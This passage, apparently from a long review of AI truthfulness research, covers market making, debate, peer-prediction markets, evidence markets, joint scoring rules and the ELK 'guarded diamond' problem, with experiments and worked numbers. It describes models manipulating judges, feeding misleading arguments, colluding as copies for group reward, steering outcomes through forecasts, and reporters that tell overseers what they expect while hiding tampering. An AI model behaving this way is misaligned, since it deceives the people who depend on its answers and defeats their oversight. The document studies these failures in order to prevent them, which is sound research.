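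The scheme also requires this short horizon. It resembles an older idea by Katja Grace, to pay a liar whenever its information changes your mind. Christiano had given up on that idea because the liar would release its information in small pieces. Suppose the adversary has ten clues on each side of a question, and each clue multiplies the odds by three. The forecast starts at 0.5 and follows the clues given so far. If the adversary gives all ten clues for "yes" and then all ten for "no", the forecast rises almost to 1 and falls back, for a total reward of about 1. If it alternates single clues, the forecast moves between 0.5 and 0.75 twenty times, for a total of 5. An adversary that maximises only its current reward gives all ten clues for one side at once.

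Hubinger would have the judge, with the predictor's help, estimate the probability that each model is planning beyond its current step, and would penalize the model's score accordingly. Hubinger would also let the adversary question saved copies of itself from earlier rounds, as in debate with cross-examination. If an earlier argument was a lie, exposing it moves the forecast back and earns the adversary a large reward. This questioning discourages the adversary from lying, but it doesn't address deception by the predictor, which is the model people will use.

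A predictor can also earn a better score by influencing the judge. Exactly forecasting a final opinion of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.611, while exactly forecasting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.325. If the judge sees its forecasts, a predictor that looks ahead could gain by making the judge more certain. Hubinger therefore wants a predictor that answers as though its answer would have no effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a newer theoretical argument that predictors indifferent to consequences are unlikely to be dangerous. Serious harm would require many false safety judgments that are consistent with one another across many queries or users, and training that ignores consequences should do little to encourage such coordination. The paper proves a bound on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor, but the bound is reassuring only if a constant in it is small,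 which the paper argues informally.

The scheme also has a cost that debate avoids. Developers have to train two different models safely, while self-play needs only one.

### Which questions the scheme could settle

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making would answer fewer questions than debate. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but a market-making judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments alone. Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbers, and each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. Two debaters can narrow the dispute to a single addition in about ten rounds, while a market-making judge would need about a thousand arguments. The commenter compared market making to NP, where a short proof is enough, and debate to the larger class PSPACE.

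Hubinger replied that a single argument is enough if the adversary may quote the predictor's answers to other questions. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument. One is that a list of one number sums to that number. The other is that the predictor gives *x* for the first half of the list and *y* for the second half, so the total is *x* + *y*.

Suppose the predictor has to add up the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If it gets any single number wrong, the adversary can correct it and earn a reward. Once the single numbers are right, the only acceptable argument about 3 and 5 leads to 8, and the only one about 2 and 7 leads to 9. If the predictor then gives 18 as the total, the adversary quotes the 8 and the 9, and the judge gets 17. Only the right total protects the predictor from losing to such corrections, and the same holds for a list of any length.

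*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), also by Hubinger, extends this method to whole computations. The judge accepts a claim about a computer's state after some step if that state follows from the predictor's answer about the previous step. The table below compares the schemes, using his updated list from *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). Each class contains the one above it.

| Scheme | Class | Questions in the class |
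|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Market making | EXP | Those a computer can answer in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those whose "yes" answers have a proof, which may be exponentially long |
| Market making with pointers | R | All those that some program can answer in a finite time |

Pointers are references to texts of any length that let the judge work with texts too long to read in full. The results are minimums, so a scheme may be able to do more than its row shows. The results assume models that score as well as possible and a judge who follows a fixed procedure and can consult the predictor freely. Hubinger says explicitly that the judge could not verify the answers. The theorem guarantees only that the answers are correct if training has reached the optimum.

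The commenter next questioned how training would reach that point. Early on, many of the predictor's answers are wrong, and the judge can't tell which. If the adversary quotes a wrong one, training on the judge's opinion rewards the predictor for repeating the mistake. If the two half-sums are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. Wrong answers can also support each other. The adversary could argue that 8 − 5 = 2 because the predictor says 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because the predictor says 8 − 5 = 2.

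Hubinger answered that the judge could in theory require every claim to rest on smaller claims, which rules out such circles for any question a computer can answer. Part of training could also go to the smaller questions. The commenter thought it plausible that some other argument would always break a circle in practice, and both wanted to see experimental results. The commenter also agreed that requiring smaller claims might work for simple algorithms, but doubted that a real judge could tell which claims are smaller. Half a list is a smaller task than the whole list, but it is much less obvious what the smaller versions of "is this painting genuine?" or "is this policy wise?" would be. Without the quoting, the judge must again reach the answer from the arguments alone, so for these questions the commenter's comparison with NP seems more realistic to me than Hubinger's table.

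### When a misleading argument sets the price

Even a perfectly trained model predicts only the judge's final opinion. That opinion is true only if the arguments that survive all replies are the true ones.

Suppose a claim is true and the judge initially gives it a probability of 0.6. A sound argument raises that to 0.9, and a misleading one then lowers it to 0.2. If the judge can follow the rebuttal, the probability returns to 0.9 and the predictor learns to predict 0.9. If the rebuttal is too technical for the judge, the probability stays at 0.2. Predicting 0.9 then incurs a penalty of 1.86, compared with 0.50 for predicting 0.2, so the predictor learns the wrong answer. The forecast is equally stable in both cases, and a developer who doesn't know whether the claim is true could not tell them apart.

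Such arguments don't have to be common. If one argument in ten thousand has this effect, a person who reads twenty at random has about a 0.2% chance of seeing one, but the adversary is rewarded for finding one. Hubinger acknowledges that, in both market making and debate, a judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He adds that a misleading argument stops earning the adversary a reward once some other argument would undo its effect on the judge. The scheme can therefore tolerate misleading arguments as long as each one has an answer that this particular judge can follow.

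The opinion may also never settle. Once the predictor says 0.7 about the Vermeer immediately, the adversary gets no reward for mentioning the restorer. Suppose it mentions the pigment and then leaves out the restorer half the time. The judge ends at 0.4 or 0.7, so the predictor's best forecast after the pigment argument is 0.55, and the adversary's next move shifts that forecast up or down by 0.15. The adversary is now rewarded more for being unpredictable than for telling the judge everything. The commenter who raised this problem doubted that training would settle on the truth. Hubinger replied that such an adversary would be considering how its own habits had shaped the predictor, which his requirement of one-step planning rules out. He conceded that ordinary training does not guarantee an adversary that plans only one step.

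Some questions would take a judge far longer to settle than any question used in training. Another commenter compared such questions to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, and asked what the predictor would do with them. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion at that point, even if that opinion is still unsettled. Hubinger would stop only when the forecasts converge, but he said he could not predict what the model would do with a question that takes longer than any it saw in training.

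### Language models trading toward a shared probability

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. A model acting as market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy of the model, the trader, wrote one sentence meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and the market maker then answered again. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten answers.

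The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuition and fairness (two parts of ETHICS). On the moral questions, accuracy means agreement with the judgments in the answer key. The baseline was the market maker's first answer.

| Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
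|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11 to 18 points on every task, while gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five. Most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came from its largest model, which improved by 17 points. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and task.

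Comparison with the baseline cannot show that the arguments caused the gains, because a model that reconsidered its answer several times without a trader might also have improved. Gho and colleagues report no such comparison. They also state that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but give no table of results for debate. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts successive probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 as settled although the answer has changed from no to yes.

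The experiment also leaves out most of Hubinger's scheme. Gho and colleagues prompted the models but trained neither. No separate judge read the arguments, so the market maker estimated the answer instead of forecasting a judge's final opinion. The researchers told the trader not to make up information, and they say they did not examine how the method would cope with deceptive models. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model answers better after reading objections, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Hubinger's two rewards would train a truthful predictor.

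An earlier project, Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), came closer to the original design. Holmes built a small version for a course on AI alignment and found that open-weight models could play the roles, but he had not yet implemented the reinforcement learning or the updates to the models. Neither project ran the experiment Hubinger asked for in 2020, which would test whether this training makes a language model better at predicting what people will think after they hear the relevant arguments.

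## The case for markets that pay without knowing the answer

Hubinger's market making still depends on a judge's opinion. Other proposals use no judge and pay forecasters by comparing their reports with each other. These proposals come from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies which payments make honesty worthwhile, and most of the theory is about human forecasters.

### When a market cannot settle

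In an ordinary prediction market, the organiser waits for the outcome and then pays. In one common version, forecasters arrive one at a time, and each replaces the market's current probability with a new one. A forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, minus the logarithm of the market's previous probability for it. Suppose the market gives a bill a 0.5 chance of passing and someone changes that to 0.8. They earn ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the bill passes and lose 0.92 if it fails. Someone who believes 0.8 expects to gain 0.19 and can't do better with any other number, because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule.

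The organiser can't verify whether the bill will reduce poverty, because nobody ever observes what would have happened without it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) also mentions economic conditions in the distant future and whether a social media post is misinformation. On such questions, the organiser can only base payments on other people's reports.

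The simplest substitute is to pay people for agreeing, but this rewards them for repeating what everyone expects. Suppose 80% of hotels are well run, and guests have a good stay 90% of the time at those hotels and 40% of the time at the rest. After one guest has a bad stay, the chance that the next guest has a good one is still 60%. A guest who is paid for matching the next review should therefore write "good" even after a bad stay.

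In 2005 economists proposed a better payment called peer prediction. The organiser converts each review into a forecast of the next review and scores that forecast. With the numbers above, a "good" review becomes a forecast that the next guest will write "good" with probability 0.85, and a "bad" review lowers that probability to 0.60. An honest guest would make the same forecasts, so a logarithmic score pays more, on average, for honesty.

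| Expected score | Guest writes "good" | Guest writes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| After a good stay | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| After a bad stay | −0.86 | −0.67 |

The organiser has to know how strongly one guest's experience predicts another's, and the payment rewards honesty only if the next guest is honest too. Later versions relax the first requirement. Most of them also collect reports in parallel and don't specify how to combine them into a single estimate.

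### Paying by the last forecast

The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues collects and combines forecasts at the same time:

1. The organiser posts a starting probability.
2. A forecaster with some private information sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a new probability.
3. The market closes with a fixed probability α. If it stays open, another forecaster arrives.
4. When the market closes, the last forecast becomes the reference. The organiser pays the last *k* forecasters a flat fee and scores everyone before them against the reference.

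Because the market closes at random, forecasters don't know when they report whether their own forecast will be the reference. Setting α = 1/(*T* + *k*) gives an average of about *T* scored forecasters.

If the reference is *r* and a forecaster reported *q*, the basic score is

*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*).

With a reference of 0.8, reporting 0.8 scores −0.50 and reporting 0.7 scores −0.53. Forecasters don't know the reference in advance, so each does best by reporting the average value they expect it to take. For an honest forecaster, that average is their current belief. They expect later forecasters to learn more, but they cannot predict whether the new information will raise or lower the estimate.

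But a forecaster can also try to influence the reference. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster's private clue leads them to a belief of 0.49, but a different clue would have led them to 0.99. The next forecaster, whose report serves as the reference, knows almost nothing extra. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.49, they earn −0.69. If they pretend to have the other clue and report 0.99, the next forecaster believes them and also reports about 0.99, so the first earns about −0.06.

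That is why the design uses a late forecaster. By the end, the reference reflects many clues that the liar has never seen, and these outweigh the lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a forecaster's own belief and the reference they expect is at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where η is the smallest probability of any clue and 1 − δ measures how similar the clues look when the claim is true and when it is false. If every clue points the right way 70% of the time, then η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 0.917, and 45 later clues bring the gap below 0.01. If clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

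If *k* is large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying while the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, are indifferent to risk and share the same prior beliefs. Different clues must lead to different beliefs, and each clue must carry a minimum amount of information without being decisive. The clues must be independent once the truth is fixed, so that forecasters agree only because they all observe the same fact. Apart from the minimum on information, these are the standard assumptions for ordinary prediction markets.

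*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) shows that forecasters can gain by hiding what they know when their signals are not independent, even in a market that pays on the real outcome. In its example, a measuring instrument always reads too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees two different readings knows that the truth lies halfway between them. An expert takes a reading on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert takes another on Tuesday. Reporting the first reading gives the public an even chance of working out the answer on Monday, while hiding it gives the expert a 75% chance of being the one to announce the answer on Tuesday. Ban's remedy is to pay less for later forecasts, which works unless the signals are perfectly correlated, as they are in this example. A self-resolving market removes the incentive to hide information by letting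 each forecaster report only once, but the incentive could return if a single language model acts as many of the forecasters.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments. They note that related schemes gave mixed results in the few tests on people, and call testing their own market the most important next step.

### Agreement that carries no information

Suppose all the forecasters ignore what they know and report 0.99. The reference is then also 0.99, and the basic score gives each of them −0.06, which is better than the −0.50 they get by honestly agreeing on 0.8. No forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, so this is also an equilibrium, and forecasters score highest when their reports carry no information.

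The market's actual payment rule is therefore slightly different. It pays each forecaster for their improvement on the previous forecast:

*r* ln(*q*ₜ/*q*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*ₜ)/(1 − *q*ₜ₋₁)).

If the previous forecast was 0.6 and the reference is 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns 0.09. When everyone reports 0.99, each forecaster repeats the one before and earns exactly zero. The exception is the first, who earns 0.64 for moving the market from 0.5 to 0.99. The rule makes empty agreement unattractive but does not exclude it. Srinivasan and colleagues analyse three such arrangements:

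| Arrangement | Result under the market's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports the same number | Still an equilibrium, but pays zero to all except the first forecaster |
| Forecasters alternate between 0 and 1 | Excluded if everyone has the same reference; pays infinitely well if each forecaster's reference is the one an even number of places later |
| Everyone reports "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes" | Still an equilibrium, and works just as honesty does |

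They consider the last of these too unlikely to matter in practice, since strangers would have to coordinate on it.

The equilibrium theorem, however, treats each forecaster as having a separate interest, so it does not cover a market where copies of one language model fill all the places and training adds up their rewards. The payments add up to the last scored forecast's improvement on the starting probability. If honest evidence takes the market from 0.5 to 0.8, the group earns about 0.19, whereas unanimous reports of 0.99 earn it 0.64. Among people, only the first forecaster benefits from those unanimous reports, but a model trained on its copies' combined rewards benefits as a whole.

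### When forecasters share a mistake

The market can be wrong even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose most models have learned the myth that Napoleon was unusually short and give it a probability of 0.9. One model has learned from better sources and gives it 0.1. The market price is 0.9, and the reference will probably be 0.9 too. The better-informed model would then lose 1.76 from its score by reporting 0.1 instead of repeating 0.9, which carries no penalty.

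In the theory, later forecasters would take the 0.1 as a sign of new information and move towards it, but only if they share the dissenter's view of how informative such a report is. A model that learned the myth from hundreds of documents may treat the report as noise.

Shared errors also reduce the number of independent clues. Forty-five copies of a model trained on the same text provide roughly one independent clue. Sampling their answers at random makes the answers differ but adds no information about the world. Using models from different companies helps only as far as their training data and methods differ, and much of that data comes from the same public web. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to making forecasters honest than to making them accurate, because it can reward them for revealing their beliefs but can't correct a false belief they all hold.

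### Training a language model on other models' answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a language model. Their method works on whole written answers instead of probabilities. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first unaided and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's reward is

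ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.06, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. If a misleading answer lowers it from 0.02 to 0.01, the reward is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help others predict both the right answers and the typical mistakes.

For the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the answer keys. The participants were four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less truthful. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy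 and worked better than using the approval of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

The same training hardly changed the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can undo deception trained into a model, but gives little evidence that it can teach a model to answer better than it originally did.

The method worked best with weak experts. Qiu and colleagues compared the scores of experts and ordinary AI judges with the correctness of individual answers:

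| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The researchers explain that a strong expert gains less from reading an honest answer because it can predict the answer without help. All these correlations are low, partly because correctness takes only two values. The negative ones are more worrying, since a 7-billion-parameter expert tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. The researchers suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers to choose one, but that choice then has to carry over to questions without known answers.

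Size also doesn't fully explain the results. In a separate test with honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert assessing 1.5-billion-parameter models.

Three of the four participants in training were honest, so the score may only detect which answers are in the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and weak experts still did well. They also had success with a model that Wen and colleagues had made misleading by training it on human approval, not by telling it to deceive. But when they varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama, the score with a 7-billion-parameter expert favoured deception once two were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert,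 it still favoured honesty at two, and the results were mixed at three. The paper's theorems cover a participant who lies alone, so they do not rule out lying by a group.

The results by subject are consistent with the problem of shared mistakes. Across models and subjects, average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but at only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem often differ from one another, whereas a popular misconception makes many models give the same wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and suggest instead that participants have more similar prior beliefs in scientific subjects.

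### Paying for evidence as well as beliefs

One response to shared mistakes is to settle the market on something that outsiders can inspect. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from the company Gensyn AI, Harvard and the University of Tokyo, describes a market in which traders can submit evidence, a probability, or both. The main example is a market on which language model is best at a particular task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly.

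The market closes after collecting *K* pieces of evidence. Each candidate's score θ is the share of the evidence that supports it, and the market picks a winner with probability proportional to exp(θ/τ). A larger τ makes the choice more random.

A trader's payment depends on a multiplier β, which falls as the market accumulates good evidence. If new evidence lowers β by *x*, and the trader changes the market's forecast from *p* to *q*, the expected payment is

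β × KL(*q*‖*p*) + *x* × *H*(*q*).

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to reward a more accurate forecast. The second pays for evidence in proportion to the remaining uncertainty *H*. If the evidence lowers β by 1, the trader earns 0.69 from this term when the market's forecast is 0.5 and 0.33 when it is 0.9. A trader with no opinion can leave the forecast unchanged and collect this second payment without risk.

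Traders might hide evidence that hurts the side they are betting on. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds *m* of the *K* pieces of evidence can change their own forecast of the draw by at most *m*/(τ*K*), summed over all candidates. With five pieces out of a hundred and τ = 1, the limit is 0.05, so hiding evidence gains very little. But at τ = 1 the draw only slightly favors the better model. If one model answers 80% of the collected questions correctly and its rival 60%, the better model wins only 55% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises that to 88%, but also raises the limit tenfold, to 0.5.

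The market price is therefore a forecast of a lottery, not the probability that the better model is really better. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the lottery and count the evidence, as long as the payments have brought in all of it. That works for questions that break down into many small tests of equal weight. It is harder to see how to break down a question such as whether a policy reduced poverty, and a thousand studies with the same flaw would still outweigh one sound study.

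Their proofs also assume that traders may withhold evidence but not invent it. To catch invented evidence, Hossain and colleagues propose an AI judge whose verdicts traders can dispute by staking money. This brings back a judge, but one that only has to check individual pieces of evidence.

### Training on questions that do resolve

A developer could avoid all this by training only on questions whose outcomes will become known, such as questions about elections, prices and court rulings. A proper scoring rule can then reward accurate forecasts without a judge or peer. The developer would hope that a model that learns to report its beliefs on these questions will also do so on questions that never resolve.

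However, the training rewards more than one way of answering questions. Suppose models are asked whether unemployment will exceed 5% next March, and are rewarded according to the official statistics. A model that forecasts unemployment and a model that forecasts the published figure give the same answer and earn the same reward. If someone later asks whether a policy caused the unemployment, no agency will publish the answer. The first model may report its belief, while the second may forecast what an official inquiry would conclude. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about feedback on behaviour applies here too.

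A developer could reduce this doubt by training a model on questions that resolve within a month and testing it on events several years away, or by training it on politics and testing it on medicine. Success would show that accuracy and calibration carry over between different kinds of questions that resolve. It would be weaker evidence about questions that never resolve, because in every test the model might still be forecasting what will later be recorded as the answer.

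Researchers can also withhold known outcomes from the other schemes and use them to check the results. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend testing their market on both questions that resolve and questions that don't.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Scoring forecasts against real outcomes creates a further problem when people act on the forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is 71%, these patients get extra care and their risk falls to 20%, far below the forecast. If the forecast is exactly 70%, they get no extra care and their risk stays at 90%, which is closer to the forecast. Under the squared-error rule, the expected penalty is 0.42 for the 71% forecast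 and 0.13 for the 70% forecast, so the most accurate forecast available is one that leads to most of these patients dying.

A model trained only on historical data cannot influence the outcomes it forecasts during training. Hudson warns that it may still start to steer outcomes if it generalises from forecasting past events accurately to a setting where its forecasts can affect what happens.

The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the treatment with the lower risk. But a single forecaster can gain by lying. If it honestly predicts 20% with care and 90% without, the patient gets care, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely predicts 95% with care, the patient gets none. The hospital then checks only the 90% forecast, for an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. By an earlier theorem, no scoring rule removes this incentive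 for a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. For each action, the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast. Suppose one forecaster falsely predicts 95% if the patient gets care, and the other honestly predicts 20%. The patient gets care, the liar's expected penalty is larger by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.56, and the honest forecaster gains that amount. If both lie, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. Neither benefits from steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, because that would improve both forecasters' accuracy equally and leave their scores unchanged.

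Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this rule and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Only scoring rules of this zero-sum form can achieve this. Forecasts about the action taken are guaranteed to be honest, but those about other actions may contain some error. Because the rewards always sum to zero, copies of a model also cannot earn the group reward that a self-resolving market could give them.

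Hudson trained forecasting models with and without the competition in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without it became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Both kinds of accuracy rose when the models were trained with competition. When a model had already learned to steer the decision-maker, competition between two slightly different forecasts from that model also corrected this faster than removing the incentive to steer did.

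The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which Hudson lists as the main theoretical gap. Applying the rule also requires observing what happens after the decision-maker acts. The rule therefore makes training safer on questions that resolve, but questions that never resolve would need a substitute for the outcome, such as the last forecast in a self-resolving market.

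## The case against both methods

On questions that never resolve, debate and market-based training both score a model against the opinion of a judge or another forecaster. Critics argue that a capable model will find ways to be believed that have little to do with being right, and that on some questions no argument could lead the judge to the truth. Milder critics accept that hearing objections helps a judge but doubt that turning the exchange into a contest adds much.

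### Rewarding whatever convinces

Debates between people often reward the better speaker. Richard Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, wrote that he had once thought debate impractical for this reason. He became more hopeful partly because of a theory by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who hold that human reasoning evolved for justifying oneself, persuading others and assessing other people's arguments, and that it is poorly suited to improving one's beliefs when thinking alone. Since people have still used this reasoning to build science, Ngo concluded that a contest between models could also lead towards the truth, even if its incentives are somewhat wrong.

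Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected in a comment on Ngo's post that reasoning cannot have evolved mainly to win arguments. If nobody in a tribe can follow a certain kind of argument, the first person born with that ability gains nothing from it in disputes. That person's arguments convince nobody else, and he or she may misjudge what the others will accept. The ability can spread only if it is useful in some other way, and searching for persuasive arguments of that kind helps only once most listeners can follow them. Yudkowsky added that if arguments had only ever been useful for persuasion, the ones people find convincing would not help anyone build a spaceship.

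Ngo agreed with the last point, saying that in his account listeners also compete to distinguish more correct arguments from less correct ones. Both men therefore accept that people's judgment of arguments tracks the truth to some extent. Training depends on how well that judgment still tracks the truth when models are strongly optimized to satisfy it.

Yudkowsky addresses this in his second comment by imagining a model that writes sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100. He assumes that the model's only goal is a high current rating and that it cannot seize control of the rating system. The model is useful only if its sentences rate higher than a person's would, so it must search harder for high ratings than a person does. Human resistance to bad arguments evolved against human persuaders, and he expects a strong enough search to "break the brain behind it".

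He illustrates the problem with a simple model. A rating *u* is the sum of a sentence's true quality *v* and the judge's error *d*. If *v* and *d* are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of a sentence with rating *u* is

*u* × var(*v*) / (var(*v*) + var(*d*)).

With both variances at 1, a sentence rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the variance of the error rises to 10, a sentence rated 11 has an expected quality of only 1, which is still above average but far below its rating. The problem is worse if the judge's errors are much larger for some kinds of sentence, because a search for high ratings leads to those kinds. Early web search engines had this problem. Pages that often mentioned "omelet" tended to contain recipes until spammers started filling their pages with the word.

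Ngo agreed and said this was one of his reasons for favouring debate. He hopes it will let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they could otherwise. In Yudkowsky's model, that means reducing the variance of the error. If an opponent's objections cut that variance from 10 to 1, true quality accounts for half of a high rating instead of one eleventh. But the opponent is also searching for persuasive statements, and its attacks on a correct answer can add error. Ngo expects debate to fail at some level of ability, and hopes it will first have helped researchers find a better method. He said he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

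Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, questioned the comparison with Go, where a single stone never rearranges the board. Debate has the same property only if no single statement can overwhelm the judge. If people have weaknesses that a search can exploit, the main task is to correct them, and debate is just a sophisticated search for approval. A third commenter suggested having the judge assess each step without seeing the earlier ones. The steps in a long mathematical proof need not be harder than those in a short one, so a model could tackle harder questions without giving the judge harder steps to check. He did not know whether arguments on other subjects could be divided this way.

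Gho and colleagues present market making as a way to avoid the problem, because it relies on an equilibrium of incentives instead of a contest of persuasion. But the forecast can also settle on a falsehood, as it does when the judge can't follow the rebuttal to a misleading argument.

### The guarded diamond

The next objection applies even if no model tries to manipulate the judge's reasoning. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A part of the system called the predictor takes the current camera footage and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022),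 an account for general readers, gives a simple example of how this could go wrong, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one.

If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, it must contain some information about the photograph. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output, computed from the predictor's internal calculations, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes that people have labelled.

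Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

| What happens | Person's label after watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Present | Present | Present |
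| A thief carries it off in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief covers the lens with a photograph | Present | Gone | Present |

If the training scenes include only the first two cases, both reporters earn the same reward, so training on the labels doesn't favour either one. Now suppose that 10 out of 1,000 scenes involve a photograph that nobody noticed. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990, so training favours the simulator. Removing the 10 wrong labels would make their rewards equal again, but it wouldn't favour the direct translator.

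Better-informed labels help up to a point. A trusted person could stage the theft by taping up the photograph, then label the scene knowing it is there. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would then lose reward. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent would still match all the labels. It would give wrong answers only about tricks that no person understands. For example, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a property of transistors that physicists have not discovered.

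The developers could also penalise complicated reporters, since a direct translator only has to find the diamond in the predictor's calculations, whereas a human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. However, if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, finding the diamond might be the more complicated task. Or the developers could compare the reporter's answers about two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. Like cross-examination in debate, this check fails if the reporter keeps its false stories consistent.

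### When an opponent or a market helps

Suppose two debaters can both read the predictor's information. Alice says the diamond is present and points to the footage. Bob says a photograph covers the lens and shows the judge a shadow that has not moved all afternoon. The judge agrees with Bob and labels the diamond as gone. A model that simulates this better-informed judge gives the true answer. Debate therefore solves the problem when a debater can show the judge the tampering.

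Debate doesn't help if the trick uses the undiscovered property of transistors. Bob can say that the footage is false, but the judge sees nothing wrong with it and has no reason to believe him. Bob would first have to teach the judge the physics. Christiano and colleagues assume that debate has overcome all its other difficulties and produces assistants that honestly do research and explain what they find. They conclude that debate could still fail, because training a network may be a more efficient way to learn something than finding an explanation that people understand. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might cost far more to train.

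The goal is a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the system without it, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to skip it. If explaining the physics exceeds that limit, the judge never learns about the trick, and training doesn't penalize a model that reports what the judge believes.

The authors admit that someone might show that people doing science can learn anything a network can learn in training, which would undermine the counterexample. They also reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, without arguing that the case is likely. They chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level. Their argument therefore shows that debate cannot guarantee honest answers, but it doesn't establish how often models will know things that nobody can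 explain to a judge with reasonable effort.

Market making explicitly rewards a human simulator, though the simulated judge has heard all the arguments instead of only watching the footage. If no argument would reveal the theft, the correct forecast of the judge's answer is still "present".

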